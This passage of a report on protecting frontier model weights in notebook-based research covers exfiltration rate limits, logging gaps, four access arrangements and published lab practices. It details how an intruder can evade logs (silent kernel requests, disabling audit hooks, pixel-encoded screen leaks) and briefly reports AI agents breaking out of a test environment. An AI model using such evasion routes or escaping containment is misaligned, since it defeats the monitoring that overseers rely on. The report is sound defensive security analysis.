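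A thief can shrink the weights first and take them out through several accounts at once. If compression divides the size by c, and k accounts each have their own limit r, the time becomes

T = S / (c × k × r)

Storing each parameter in half a byte gives c = 2. Thieves can compress weights much further, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Ordinary compression methods have to keep a model quick to run, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief has to decompress the weights only once, so can use a method that is slow and takes a lot of compute. The paper concludes that thefts that would once have taken months may now take days. The factor of ten in the table below is an illustration.

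| | 1 MB per second per account | 10 kB per second per account |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, one account | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Half the size, one account | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| A tenth of the size, one account | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A tenth of the size, ten accounts | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

Ten accounts and tenfold compression together cancel the whole benefit of the slower rate. The limit should therefore apply to everything that leaves the protected network, not just to each account. With a total limit of 10 kB per second, accounts gain nothing by colluding, because they share the same allowance.

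A total of 10 kB per second may be workable. It allows 864 MB a day, or 17 MB for each of 50 researchers, which is enough for 57 charts of 300 kB. RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers would let out about twice as much. The limit would have to work as a daily allowance, because a 300 kB chart would take 30 seconds to appear at a steady 10 kB per second. Lena could look at results all day but couldn't copy out a large dataset.

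Tenfold compression would still cut the theft to 116 days under the shared limit. But the thief would have to use the entire allowance every day, and the 50 researchers sharing it would complain that their charts had stopped loading. A thief who took a tenth of the allowance might escape notice, but the theft would again take 3.2 years.

None of this helps much with small models. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, is 3.5 GB and would take four days to send out at 10 kB per second. A cloud key or the main idea behind a new training method fits into a single line of printed text, so no usable limit on volume would stop it from leaking.

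## What can be recorded of a notebook session, and what escapes the record?

Limits on output can't stop every theft, so an organisation also needs to find out afterwards what ran in a kernel. The notebook file leaves out much of what happened. Logs taken elsewhere fill many of the gaps, but the logs a researcher can't alter contain little about her code, because the processes that record it are usually ones she controls.

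### Four cells and five runs

Suppose Lena has a notebook with three cells. She runs them in order, changes the second and runs it again, but forgets to rerun the third, which draws a chart. An intruder who controls her laptop then adds and runs a fourth cell, which starts a separate program that copies a 40 GB file of weights. The weights are for a different model, and Lena's account has permission to read them. The intruder deletes the cell, and Jupyter saves the notebook.

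| Run | Cell | What ran | What the saved file keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Load a small model | The code, numbered 1 |
| 2 | Second | Choose layer 12 | Nothing |
| 3 | Third | Draw a chart of the chosen layer | The code and chart, numbered 3 |
| 4 | Second, edited | Choose layer 20 | The new code, numbered 4 |
| 5 | Fourth | Start the copying program | Nothing |

A reader of the saved notebook would think the chart shows layer 20, but it shows layer 12. The kernel numbers each cell execution with a counter, so the missing 2 is a sign that Lena replaced something. Nobody would notice the missing 5, because no cell has a higher number. Gaps are also normal in notebooks that aren't misleading, and the counter resets when the kernel restarts.

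The intruder didn't need a cell, because a program using Lena's login can send code to the kernel without adding it to the notebook. Jupyter's messaging specification also lets the sender keep a request out of the execution count.

The file also records little of what the kernel holds in memory. Siddik and colleagues describe Kishu, a tool that returns a notebook's variables to an earlier state without restarting the kernel. If someone uses such a tool, even a complete list of runs wouldn't be enough to work out the current variables unless it included the reversals.

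Saving every version of a notebook in a code repository helps only a little, because stored versions don't show how people worked in between. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025) cites earlier work by Raghunandan and colleagues, who compared stored versions of the same notebooks and found that they can change drastically from one to the next. The 2025 study used a Jupyter plugin to log the work as it happened. This method suits volunteers, but an intruder could avoid the log by sending code without using the page where the plugin runs.

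### The gap Cao described

Phuong Cao, a research scientist at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, wrote in *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* that nobody had developed a security monitoring system specifically for Jupyter. Network monitors work poorly because Jupyter's traffic travels over encrypted WebSockets, and Jupyter's own logs are mostly useful to developers for usability and performance, not for finding abusive users.

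Cao proposes two tools and wants the Jupyter project to adopt both. One is a network monitor that looks for intruders posing as legitimate users and learns new attacks from honeypots. The other is an auditing kernel with built-in tracing that logs the user's commands, starting with Python. The short workshop paper describes these tools without building them and doesn't measure how many attacks existing logs would miss.

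Progress on kernel auditing and WebSocket parsing has been slow. Jupyter's security group talked to the developers of Zeek, an open-source network monitor, in June 2023 and planned a joint workshop for that October. Meeting notes from Jupyter (2024) record in January that a joint proposal was "not progressing" because the collaborators had no time. In February, Joe Lucas of NVIDIA suggested writing a guide to the evidence an IT department should preserve after a suspected break-in. Cao's slides from November 2024 still list both as research problems. By then Zeek could analyse WebSocket connections in general, but no auditing kernel seems to have been widely adopted, then or since.

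### Web requests at the proxy

A proxy in front of the notebook servers can log every web request, including those that open a notebook, save it or start a kernel. Running a cell doesn't create a new request, because the code travels as a message inside a WebSocket the browser has already opened. The proxy's log would show that Lena's browser connected to her kernel at 13:10 and disconnected at 17:40. The copying program moves its 40 GB inside the cluster, so even the proxy's traffic volume would look normal.

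Zeek's developers list "proper support" for WebSocket analysis as a benefit of upgrading from version 6.0 to version 7. According to Zeek's documentation, the standard WebSocket log contains the time, the network addresses, the web address requested, the browser's identification string and the options the two sides agreed on. It has no field for the messages, so for a notebook the log would identify the connection to a kernel but not the code. An organisation could probably write its own Jupyter parser, since Zeek lets users adapt the analysis.

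A parser would work only where the traffic isn't encrypted. On the San Diego cluster that Thomas and colleagues describe, traffic from the Satellite proxy to the compute nodes is unencrypted, so a monitor there could read the cells. If the centre encrypted that traffic, the monitor could no longer read them, and the recording would have to be built into the proxy, which would still handle the decrypted messages.

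### The server's own events

Jupyter also has an events system, which writes structured records that other programs can search. It covers the management of servers, files and kernels.

Debian's copy of Jupyter Server 2.15 defines three groups of events, for file operations, connections to a gateway server, and actions on kernels. Jupyter Server's *Make kernel_id as a conditional optional field* proposes a definition of the kernel events that covers starting, interrupting, shutting down and restarting a kernel, but not running a cell. In the example, the server would record that Lena's kernel started at lunchtime but would have no event for the intruder's code.

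JupyterHub can record when users' servers start and stop, but its *Event logging and telemetry* explains that an administrator must first choose where to send these events. An older version of JupyterHub's documentation warns that they are "not a complete record", because the hub logs only successful actions that it performed itself. If a compute node fails and stops Lena's server, the hub logs no event. The events can help establish who had a server running at a given time, but an investigator should also check the scheduler's records.

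### The code on its way to the kernel

The messages between the server and the kernel contain the code. In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*, Elgridly (2017) asked Jupyter's mailing list how to record them, because his users would be working with US federal data and the auditors wanted to know what people were doing. Thomas Kluyver, a Jupyter developer, replied that no setting existed but suggested two places to add one.

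An organisation could attach another client to the kernel to record the cells that the kernel rebroadcasts. This would miss an intruder's cell sent as one of the "silent" commands that jupysec looks for, and the client would need to learn of every new kernel. Kluyver thought it more robust to record in the notebook server, which receives the code before the kernel does. A recorder there would also capture silent requests, but not code from a program that connects directly to the kernel, or commands typed in a terminal.

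Databricks, which sells a data-analysis platform with its own notebooks, offers this kind of log. According to Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs*, the log contains the text of each command, the notebook's identifier, the running time and whether the command succeeded, but the field for the result is empty. The log is off by default, and the platform records when an administrator turns it on or off.

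With a log like that, an investigator could read all five of Lena's runs in order, including the deleted cell. The entry for run 5 would show the command that started the copying program, but not what the program did. If the command only launched a script with an innocent-sounding name, the investigator would need to find the script.

Code can also run well after the kernel receives it. A cell can start a background task that waits until midnight, or display a button that runs a function when someone clicks it. The click reaches the kernel as a different type of message, so a recorder that saves only execute_request messages would miss it.

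### Python's audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has been able to report its own actions from inside the process. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document for this feature, describes audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls when certain events happen, such as compiling code, importing a library, opening a file or connecting to a network address. A hook receives the event's name and details, and can log the event, block it or end the process. Python's interface has no way to remove a hook once it is added.

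Dower wanted hooks because logs from outside Python lack context. An operating system might log that a program had started listening on a port, but nothing about the code responsible. Tools that watch for particular programs can also miss the same action in Python. For example, an administrator may get an alert when someone runs curl, a common download program, but not when someone uses Python's own download function.

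In Lena's kernel, a hook would receive the intruder's code when Python compiled it, whether or not the request was silent. If the code downloaded more Python and ran it, the hook would also receive that code, which a message log can't capture. Current versions of Python also raise an event when code starts another program, so the hook could log the copying command. The hook couldn't record the copying program reading the 40 GB, because that program isn't written in Python and doesn't raise these events. Compiled libraries inside the kernel can also open files without going through Python's functions.

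Hooks are a poor barrier against hostile code, and Dower didn't intend them as one. He explains that every past attempt to sandbox Python failed because Python itself needs the functions a sandbox would have to remove. For instance, a sandbox that stopped people from turning text into running code would also stop Python from importing libraries. Dower argues that detecting an intruder matters more than early prevention, which tends to push attackers towards less visible methods.

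Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" a hook added from Python. A security-sensitive hook must be compiled code installed before Python starts. The documentation also says administrators should remove modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as ctypes. But PyTorch uses ctypes, so a research kernel that runs PyTorch has to keep it, which leaves even a properly installed hook open to attack by code in the same process.

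Heimes (2021), a Python developer who approved the design, described hooks as a way to analyse an event after it has happened, and noted that they may not fire late in Python's shutdown. Dower measured no significant slowdown when no hook was installed, but did not measure how much a hook slows Python when it runs. Dower and Heimes (2019), in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, called hooks "one piece of a complete security solution", which fairly describes their use in a notebook.

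### Program starts and file reads

Linux can log system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Its log would show that Lena's kernel process started the copying program, and that this program opened the weights file and created a new file. It would also record the same command if someone ran it in a terminal. The log wouldn't show which cell started the program. If the copying program ran in a microVM, the host's log wouldn't include its system calls, because a separate copy of Linux handles them.

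The service that stores the weights has its own log, which would show that Lena's account read 40 GB at 14:03 using a particular compute node, whichever program did the reading. This entry is the most likely to raise an alarm, since Lena had no reason to use that model. If she had loaded it that morning, another read would look much less suspicious. The node might also have kept a local copy, which the program could read without contacting the storage service. Under a shared service account, the entry wouldn't name Lena.

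An investigator could start from the 40 GB read, find the program on that node that opened the file at 14:03, and trace it to Lena's kernel. The audit hook or message log would then show the code that ran. This works only if the machines' clocks agree and the logs share identifiers, such as process numbers. With the storage and system-call logs alone, the investigator would know that something in Lena's kernel copied the file, but not what else the intruder had tried.

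A more careful intruder would leave less behind. If Lena had already loaded the valuable model into her kernel, the intruder could print its numbers as ordinary output, without starting a program or opening a file. The storage log would show only Lena's legitimate read, and the system-call log only normal traffic between the kernel and the notebook server. A log of the code might contain just a line that prints a variable with an uninformative name. To find this theft, the organisation would have to record the outputs, or at least their sizes, so Databricks' empty result field would be a serious gap.

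### Getting records out of the user's reach

Anyone who controls Lena's account can alter whatever her processes write.

| Log | Where it comes from | What someone with Lena's account could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Proxy on another machine | Avoid it by connecting from inside the cluster |
| JupyterHub events | Hub, under another account | Nothing without breaking into the hub |
| Jupyter Server events | Notebook server, under Lena's account | Stop or change them |
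| Code messages | Notebook server, under Lena's account | Stop or change them, or connect to the kernel directly |
| Audit hooks | Inside the kernel process | Disable or falsify them |
| System calls | Host's operating system | Nothing without root |
| Weight reads | Storage service | Nothing without breaking into the service |

The proxy, the hub and the storage service should already run on other machines, so their logs are never on Lena's compute node. The system-call log is written on the node, but root owns it, and a root process can send it within seconds to a collector, a separate machine that stores logs. An intruder who later gained root could stop new entries but couldn't erase those already sent, provided the collector doesn't let the node delete anything.

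The other three logs need more care, because a hostile cell could switch them off. The notebook server can send each cell's text to the collector and wait for confirmation before passing the cell to the kernel, so a cell that attacks the logger is recorded before it runs. A compiled audit hook can do the same when Python compiles the code. Entries from that kernel after the attack are unreliable, and the collector should raise an alarm if a busy kernel stops sending them. Running the server under a different account from the kernel would protect the logs better, as long as users can't open a terminal under the server's account.

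The organisation must also decide what happens when logging fails. According to Jupyter MCP Server's *Audit*, Datalayer's connection for AI agents keeps no audit record itself, but can send every tool call to a logging component that the operator supplies. If that component fails to load, the program does not start. If it fails later, the call still goes ahead and the program writes an error message. Datalayer reasons that a fault in the audit system shouldn't take down the service it monitors.

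Running cells while the log collector is down is a sensible default for most users, but on servers with access to valuable model weights it gives an intruder a reason to break the logging first. On those servers, the kernel should not run new cells until the collector is back. A collector failure would then stop everyone's work, so the organisation would need a spare collector.

### Secrets and privacy

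A log of code soon fills with credentials because people type keys into cells. *Monitoring Notebook Command Logs With Static Analysis Tools*, a Databricks blog post by Fiorito, describes a notebook that prints a database address containing the password when a connection fails. Audit hooks can also collect secrets, because Python's event for a web request includes the request's headers, where programs usually put access tokens.

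Databricks' *Audit log reference* strongly discourages customers from moving the logs off its platform, because the contents could expose sensitive data. But for an organisation running Jupyter, copying logs to another machine protects them from the kernel's user. Software can remove strings that look like known types of key before the logs are copied, but it will miss unusual ones. The machine that receives the logs therefore needs protection at least as strong as that of the systems whose passwords it may hold. Where the notebooks are used to work on frontier models, the logged code will also reveal research methods that the laboratory wants to keep secret.

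Logging full outputs would be worse, since the log would gradually acquire copies of the data and perhaps parts of the weights. Recording the size, type and a digest of each output is a reasonable compromise. It would show that a kernel had sent 5 GB of text in an afternoon, without creating another copy to steal.

Researchers have their own reasons to object to a complete log, since it shows when they work, how often they make mistakes and which ideas they abandoned. Even Jupyter Server's proposed kernel events, which contain no code, are labelled as personal data. Cao wants an open collection of Jupyter logs for security research, but says that how to anonymise and share them safely still needs study.

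An organisation can limit the intrusion by recording code only in sessions that have access to protected weights. It can also require two people to approve opening a named researcher's log, keep managers from using it to judge performance, and delete it after a fixed period. These rules also help security, because researchers who feel watched may move their work to machines with no logging.

### Volume, and agents that run many sessions

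Logging the code takes little space. If 50 researchers each run 50 cells a day and an entry averages 1 kB, the log grows by 2.5 MB a day. Logging system calls takes much more, because starting Python and importing its libraries can open thousands of files. If each start opens 5,000 files and there are 500 starts a day, the log gains 2.5 million entries a day from startup alone. It makes sense to log program starts, network connections and access to the weight folders, and to leave out routine library files.

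Reading the logs is harder than storing them. Cao's slides cite 100,000 notices a day from NCSA's host logs, which would take one person 278 hours to read at ten seconds each. Cao also warns that monitoring could slow scientific computing unacceptably as network traffic grows.

Fiorito faced a similar problem with up to hundreds of users running thousands of commands a day. He groups the commands from each session in the order they ran, then passes them to Pysa, a tool that traces how data moves through Python code. Pysa can detect when one cell reads a password and a later cell prints it, which a search for suspicious words would miss. An organisation could write similar rules for weights. Fiorito says such checks don't replace access controls, and his post gives no figures for missed problems or false alarms.

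AI agents can run more cells than people can review. Twenty agents that each run a cell every ten seconds produce 172,800 cells a day. At 30 seconds per cell, reading them would take 1,440 hours, or the working day of 180 people. Datalayer advises keeping the whole audit record, never just a sample, which is practical because a day's cells at 1 kB each take up only about 173 MB. People can read a random sample and whatever the automatic checks flag. A language model can help with the checks, though hostile code can mislead it. Each record should name both the agent and the person it works for.

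Monitoring what code does outside the kernel may be more practical. When someone on the mailing list asked in 2020 how Elgridly had solved his problem, he replied that his team had instead satisfied the auditors by monitoring network use and sending alerts about large outgoing transfers. In some cases they also restricted transfers to their own private cloud network. The alerts depend on how much data leaves, so 20 agents working on a loaded model without sending much out would trigger few of them. The theft of a single key would not trigger one either, and an investigator looking for it would still need the text of the cells.

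## How could research near frontier weights stay interactive?

If Lena's kernel holds the weights of a frontier model, a hostile cell can print them. Output limits can only slow the theft, and logs can only record it. An organisation can protect the weights better by moving them away from the cells she types. It could show her the kernel through a remote display, put a service between her kernel and the model, or have her write code on a substitute model and submit it as a job. These arrangements make the weights harder to copy but can make her wait longer for an answer.

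### One experiment on one layer

Suppose a frontier model confidently gives wrong dates for some historical events. Lena has 200 prompts of 100 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), and the model gets half of them wrong. She wants to record one layer's activations and look for a difference between the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Then she wants to switch off the part of the layer that seems responsible and run the prompts again. Her next step depends on the results.

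Assume the layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each. Her activations then come to

16,384 × 100 × 200 × 2 bytes ≈ 655 MB

That would use up 38 days of Lena's allowance, since a shared limit of 10 kB per second gives each of 50 researchers 17 MB a day. The average difference between the two halves is only 33 kB. Lena therefore needs to run code where the full activations are stored, but she rarely needs to copy them out.

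### Weights in the researcher's own kernel

Lena asks for access to the model, Omar approves the request, and the system mounts the weights for a few hours. A frontier model doesn't fit on one computer, so her kernel directs worker processes that run with her permissions on several machines. Once the model has loaded, most cells take seconds. In one afternoon, she compares the two halves, sees that the difference lies in a few numbers, switches those off and reruns the prompts.

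Lena can copy the weights, and so can anyone who controls her laptop during the session or wrote a library she imports. Omar approved the session without seeing the cells. The organisation can block outside connections from the machines and log each cell and each read of the weights. Code could still pass off weights as ordinary results, slowly enough to stay under the output limit. It could also copy them to a less protected folder inside the organisation, where someone could steal them later.

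Giving researchers their own copy of the weights is weaker still. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent.

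### A kernel seen through a remote display

The organisation can instead keep the notebook, kernel and weights in a closed environment and send Lena's laptop only a picture of the screen. Health researchers already work this way. The 2024 paper *OpenSAFELY* describes the usual trusted research environment, a secure system for analysing confidential data. Researchers open the data through a remote desktop and can take out results such as tables and charts, but not the data itself.

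Inside the environment, Lena works almost as fast as she would with the weights in her own kernel. She has to wait when she wants to bring in a new library or take out a chart, because somebody has to check whatever enters or leaves. The administrators also have to turn off copying and pasting between the remote desktop and her laptop, or she could get around the check.

The kernel's messages never reach the laptop, so malware there can't collect them, but it can type into the remote session and record the screen. Hostile code could display data as black and white squares of 8 by 8 pixels. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each picture would carry about 4 kB, and at ten pictures a second, copying out a terabyte would take about nine and a half months. The environment should record the session, because someone watching the recording would notice the squares. Hurel and colleagues list session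 logging and environments that allow no exports among their controls against model theft.

RAND suggests an isolated room where people work in person. Attackers then can't go through a researcher's laptop and need somebody in the room with a camera. Researchers have to travel there, and the environment still has to keep its users apart, because anyone who can read the weights inside it can make another copy there.

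### A service that holds the weights

Lena's kernel could also run outside the protected network and call functions on a service that keeps the model in its own memory. In her first call, she sends the prompts and requests one layer's average activations over each half. The service returns two lists of 16,384 numbers. In the next call, she names five positions in those lists, and the service sets the activations there to zero while the model runs and returns the new answers. Each call could take seconds, since the service keeps the model loaded for everyone. NDIF, described earlier, already gives researchers this kind of access to large open models.

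Only the service's operators, or someone who breaks into it, can copy the weights directly. The security team approves the functions in advance. The service logs each call on a machine that Lena doesn't control, so malicious code in her kernel can't erase the record. A log entry that lists the user, the layer and the size of the result is easier to check than a page of Python.

The danger lies in what callers can work out from the answers. Many steps inside a language model multiply their input by a matrix of weights:

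Y = W × X

Here X holds the inputs for many tokens, W is the matrix and Y holds the outputs. A caller who can see both X and Y for 16,384 sufficiently different tokens can solve for W with ordinary algebra. Lena's 200 prompts contain 20,000 tokens, so an innocent-looking request for the raw numbers before and after one such step might reveal all of W. Rounding and the steps that aren't simple multiplications make this harder in practice.

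A limit on the size of results protects against this even if the security team missed the danger. The matrix in the example is 537 MB, a month of Lena's daily allowance, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 3,700 times that size. The limit works less well if a function lets callers compress the numbers first, so the service shouldn't run arbitrary code next to the weights.

A thief could also train another model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for people who can only query a model and high for people who can read its internals. These ratings, which they describe as indicative, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The high rating covers activations and weights together, so it doesn't show how much safer a service is if it returns only activations.

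How fast Lena can work depends on which functions the service offers. If she wants to know which earlier tokens the layer relied on and no function returns that, she has to request one and wait while the security team considers what it could leak. A service that covers the common experiments would be enough for most days of research, but would work least well for ideas nobody had planned for.

### Reviewed code run as a job

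Alternatively, Lena writes her analysis without access to the frontier model and submits it as a reviewed job, as described earlier. She uses a dummy model with the same structure but random weights to check that the code runs. She can't use it to study wrong dates, because it hasn't been trained on any history. For that she uses a small trained model, if it makes the same mistakes.

No one person can copy the weights unless a harmful script gets past the reviewer. The organisation keeps a record of the exact code and settings for every run. The remaining attacks are code written to mislead the reviewer and theft split across several jobs that each look harmless.

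The cost is waiting. If a question takes n steps, Lena can plan k of them in advance for each job, and each round of review and queuing takes time w, the total wait is

T = (n / k) × w

If she runs 12 steps, one per job, and each round takes four hours, she waits 48 hours, or six working days. If she can plan four steps at a time, she waits 12 hours.

| | Weights in Lena's kernel | Remote display | Service | Reviewed job |
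|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | Lena, or anyone who controls her account or laptop | Anyone inside can copy them within the environment, but taking them out is slow | The service's operators, or someone who breaks into it | Someone who gets a harmful script past the reviewer |
| What people approve | The session | The person, and whatever enters or leaves | The functions, and who may call them | The code and settings of each run |
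| What the isolation separates | The kernel from the internet | The kernel and weights from the laptop | The model from the kernel | The running job from the researcher |
| What the log holds | Cells and reads of the weights | The same, plus the screen | Every call and the size of its result | Exact code, settings and results |
| Wait for an answer | Seconds | Seconds to see it, hours or days to take it out | Seconds, or days or weeks if it needs a new function | Hours or days |
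| Attack that remains | Weights passed off as ordinary output | Malware or a camera that records the screen | Combined calls, or distillation | Misleading code, or a theft spread over several jobs |

The waiting times are estimates, and an organisation with quick reviewers would have shorter waits. A laboratory could also combine arrangements, running small models in ordinary notebooks and keeping its most valuable model behind a service.

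### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The most detailed public accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe how staff get permission to access model weights, but not what a researcher's session looks like after that. Neither OpenAI's posts from 2024 and August 2026 nor the main text of Anthropic's 2025 report mentions notebooks, so it is unclear which of the four arrangements either company uses.

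OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person must approve a request for storage that contains weights, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. The clusters block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, and OpenAI uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks". It withholds the details of how it detects theft. OpenAI writes that fast-moving research sometimes needs exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate. A notebook with direct access to the weights could be such an exception or normal practice.

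Anthropic describes its practice in its May 2025 report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it activated with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This resembles the approval Omar gives Lena. Staff devices run only approved programs, which makes it harder to infect a researcher's laptop but doesn't limit what she types into a remote kernel. Anthropic also wrote that it still needed to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

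In May 2025, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 standard. The term covers anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, including the people most likely to run notebooks near the weights. The standard still covers an outsider who steals a researcher's login, but not a researcher with such access who turns dishonest. Anthropic said it was working on stronger protection against insiders for higher levels.

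Both companies have also described plans, as distinct from current practice. Anthropic said it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and called its limits on outgoing data a step towards that. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach an AI processor that passes workload attestation. According to the post, this and its other proposals still need research and investment.

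The newest statement is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reports that it quickly restored a more limited way to execute code and then examined the workloads one by one. Model-written code now has to run in a stronger sandbox, and a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Many workloads were still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

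These changes guard against the models more than against researchers, and the post doesn't describe how staff access the weights. It makes a rare admission of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reports that monitoring the models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### Dummy data and public logs in OpenSAFELY

Health researchers have faced the same conflict for longer, because patient records are useful to study and dangerous to copy. OpenSAFELY, a platform built at the University of Oxford, lets researchers analyse family doctors' patient records in England without seeing them. It works like the reviewed job, except that people check the results instead of the code.

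According to OpenSAFELY, a researcher writes the analysis on their own computer against dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform packages the code, sends it to the data centre that already holds the records, and runs it there automatically. The researcher then sees tables and graphs inside the secure environment. To take any of these out, they must explain what each file shows, and at least two trained people check that the files reveal nothing about an individual. Most requests take less than seven days.

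The platform records every run in public and requires researchers to publish their code within 12 months of running it on real data. This is possible because researchers write the code without seeing patients' records, so it can't contain patients' details. An AI laboratory wouldn't publish its methods, but it could keep the same kind of log for its security staff. The log would need less protection than a record of everything typed in a notebook.

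According to the platform's website (OpenSAFELY, 2026), people at 30 organisations had used it by spring 2026, for over 200 projects and over 100 published outputs. Its public log had reached request number 26,291 on June 12, 2026. If the numbers roughly count the requests, that is up to about 130 per project on average, although some requests were for the platform's own internal work. Researchers evidently still try again many times even when they can't see the data.

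The same log lists a University of Manchester job that started at 15:24 that day and failed, and another from the same project that started at 17:49 and succeeded. A second attempt within an afternoon seems possible, at least for some jobs, because researchers can see results inside the environment before anyone checks them for release. If each round took two and a half hours, Lena's 12 steps would take about 30 hours, compared with 12 weeks if she had to wait a week for release each time.

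Research outputs should be easier to check for leaked weights than for leaked health data. A single row in a health table can identify a patient, so a person has to read it, but a few kilobytes of activations reveal very little of a large model. An automatic size limit could therefore let most of Lena's charts through immediately and leave people to review the large or unusual ones.

The Bennett Institute's *Messy data to meaningful insights* (2026), from the Oxford group that builds OpenSAFELY, claims that researchers can explore the data unhindered without ever seeing raw records. That is the builders' own view, and the group's other pages qualify it. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* warns that the software can invent medical codes that look right but don't exist, so any later step that filters by code finds nothing. Lena would have a similar problem with a dummy model,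 because code that selects the most active numbers for wrong dates would run without errors but select noise.

The method also takes effort to learn. The Bennett Institute's *Co-pilots give newcomers a helping hand* (2025) describes pairing new users with experienced ones, beginning with a pilot phase of 50 projects. Relying on one platform is also risky. OpenSAFELY runs in the data centres of two companies, and since January 2026 researchers have had no access to the data held by one of them, Optum, because its funding arrangements with the health service are unsettled. A laboratory that relied on a single service for research on its weights could lose months of work to a similar dispute or a long outage.

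### Complaints about trusted research environments

Some trusted research environments offer notebooks. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes one where researchers analyse approved data files in Jupyter Notebook or RStudio, a similar tool for the R language. The data's owner reviews results by hand before release, and the team had not yet built a system to monitor exports. Notebooks can evidently work in a closed environment, but the protection in this one depends on a person checking each file carefully.

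*Unlocking the potential of the UK 100,000 Genomes Project*, a 2022 article, calls Genomics England's secure environment "frustrating and uninviting". Researchers lost work and data when the service was interrupted. Staff had to check scripts before anyone could bring them in, so people tended to adapt the tools already there even when others would have suited them better. A similar rule in an AI laboratory could narrow the methods that safety researchers try, and there would be no record of the experiments they didn't run.

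Some of the problems at Genomics England had little to do with security. Users had few opportunities for training and no forum for sharing scripts, and many didn't know the Linux command line. OpenSAFELY's pairing scheme addresses such problems without loosening any rules.

The complaints are older and stronger where researchers had to travel. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes work in a monitored room in Edinburgh over 442 days in 2017 and 2018, where several problems lengthened the projects. *The Good, the Bad, the Clunky*, a 2018 list of grievances, includes journeys to safe rooms and overly strict checks on results. It suggests training researchers to check their own results, with experts available for advice. OpenSAFELY now trains researchers to do this and expects them to check their results before its own checkers review them.

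These accounts come from people who had bad experiences, and they don't measure how much research was lost. They cover different systems over several years, so one badly run service is unlikely to explain all the friction.

### The disagreement over speed

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes the strictest published position, a ban on interactive coding. The reasoning for such a ban is that an attacker may control a researcher's laptop or be the researcher. If unreviewed cells can read the weights and return results to the laptop, the attacker can copy the weights out. Stopping the theft then depends on noticing it in time, which is hard when an attacker with a government's resources can proceed slowly.

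This is a strong argument against mounting a frontier model in an ordinary kernel. It is weaker against the service, where even a notebook running hostile code has no way to read the weights. How secure the service is depends on how well its functions and limits are chosen. Someone who distrusts those choices would accept only the reviewed job.

The opposing view is that slow access also does damage. People look for workarounds, as they did at the San Diego centre when the secure way took more effort. Research may also move to weaker models or not happen. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning by other researchers that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". They also cite work by Casper and others, who argue that rigorous outside audits need access to a model's internals, because its answers alone can mislead an auditor about the causes of its behaviour.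 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, which can include internal components. A laboratory whose security prevented outsiders from examining its weights would have trouble keeping that commitment.

The evidence for workarounds applies less well to frontier weights. Researchers in San Diego could still start an insecure notebook, but Lena can't mount a model that exists only inside an enclave. In a well-run laboratory, the workaround is more likely to be a request for an exception, and both companies acknowledge exceptions in their reports. If a laboratory grants enough of them, the strict rule protects very little. People might also save large sets of activations outside the protected area to explore them freely.

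OpenSAFELY partly supports the strict side, since many researchers have done useful work on it without direct access to the data. But the platform offers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and people put up with more inconvenience for that. Its use so far has probably been mostly for COVID-19 research, because it invited applications on other subjects only in early 2026 (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non-COVID research from today*, 2026). Medical studies also tend to begin with a defined question and a planned analysis, whereas Lena's question changed when she saw the first chart.

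Some researchers see less interactivity as an advantage. Bennett Institute (2025) argues that dummy data encourages people to start from a hypothesis and discourages them from changing course during the research. RSE TRE Community's *Sight unseen* (2023), notes from a discussion among engineers of trusted research environments, lists less fishing for a significant result among the benefits of hiding data. It also records doubts about whether hiding data is necessary if the data is already anonymous. Lena could fool herself by fishing for a result too, if she looked at 80 layers and reported the one with a striking pattern. She could guard against that by exploring interactively on some of the prompts and testing the result in a reviewed job on the rest.

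The disagreement depends partly on facts that nobody has published, including how many interpretability experiments need the raw weights, how many need only activations, and how often a finding on a small model holds for a large one. If activations are usually enough, a service could satisfy most researchers without giving any notebook access to the weights. A laboratory could start to find out by counting the functions its researchers request, the exceptions it grants, and the days researchers spend waiting.
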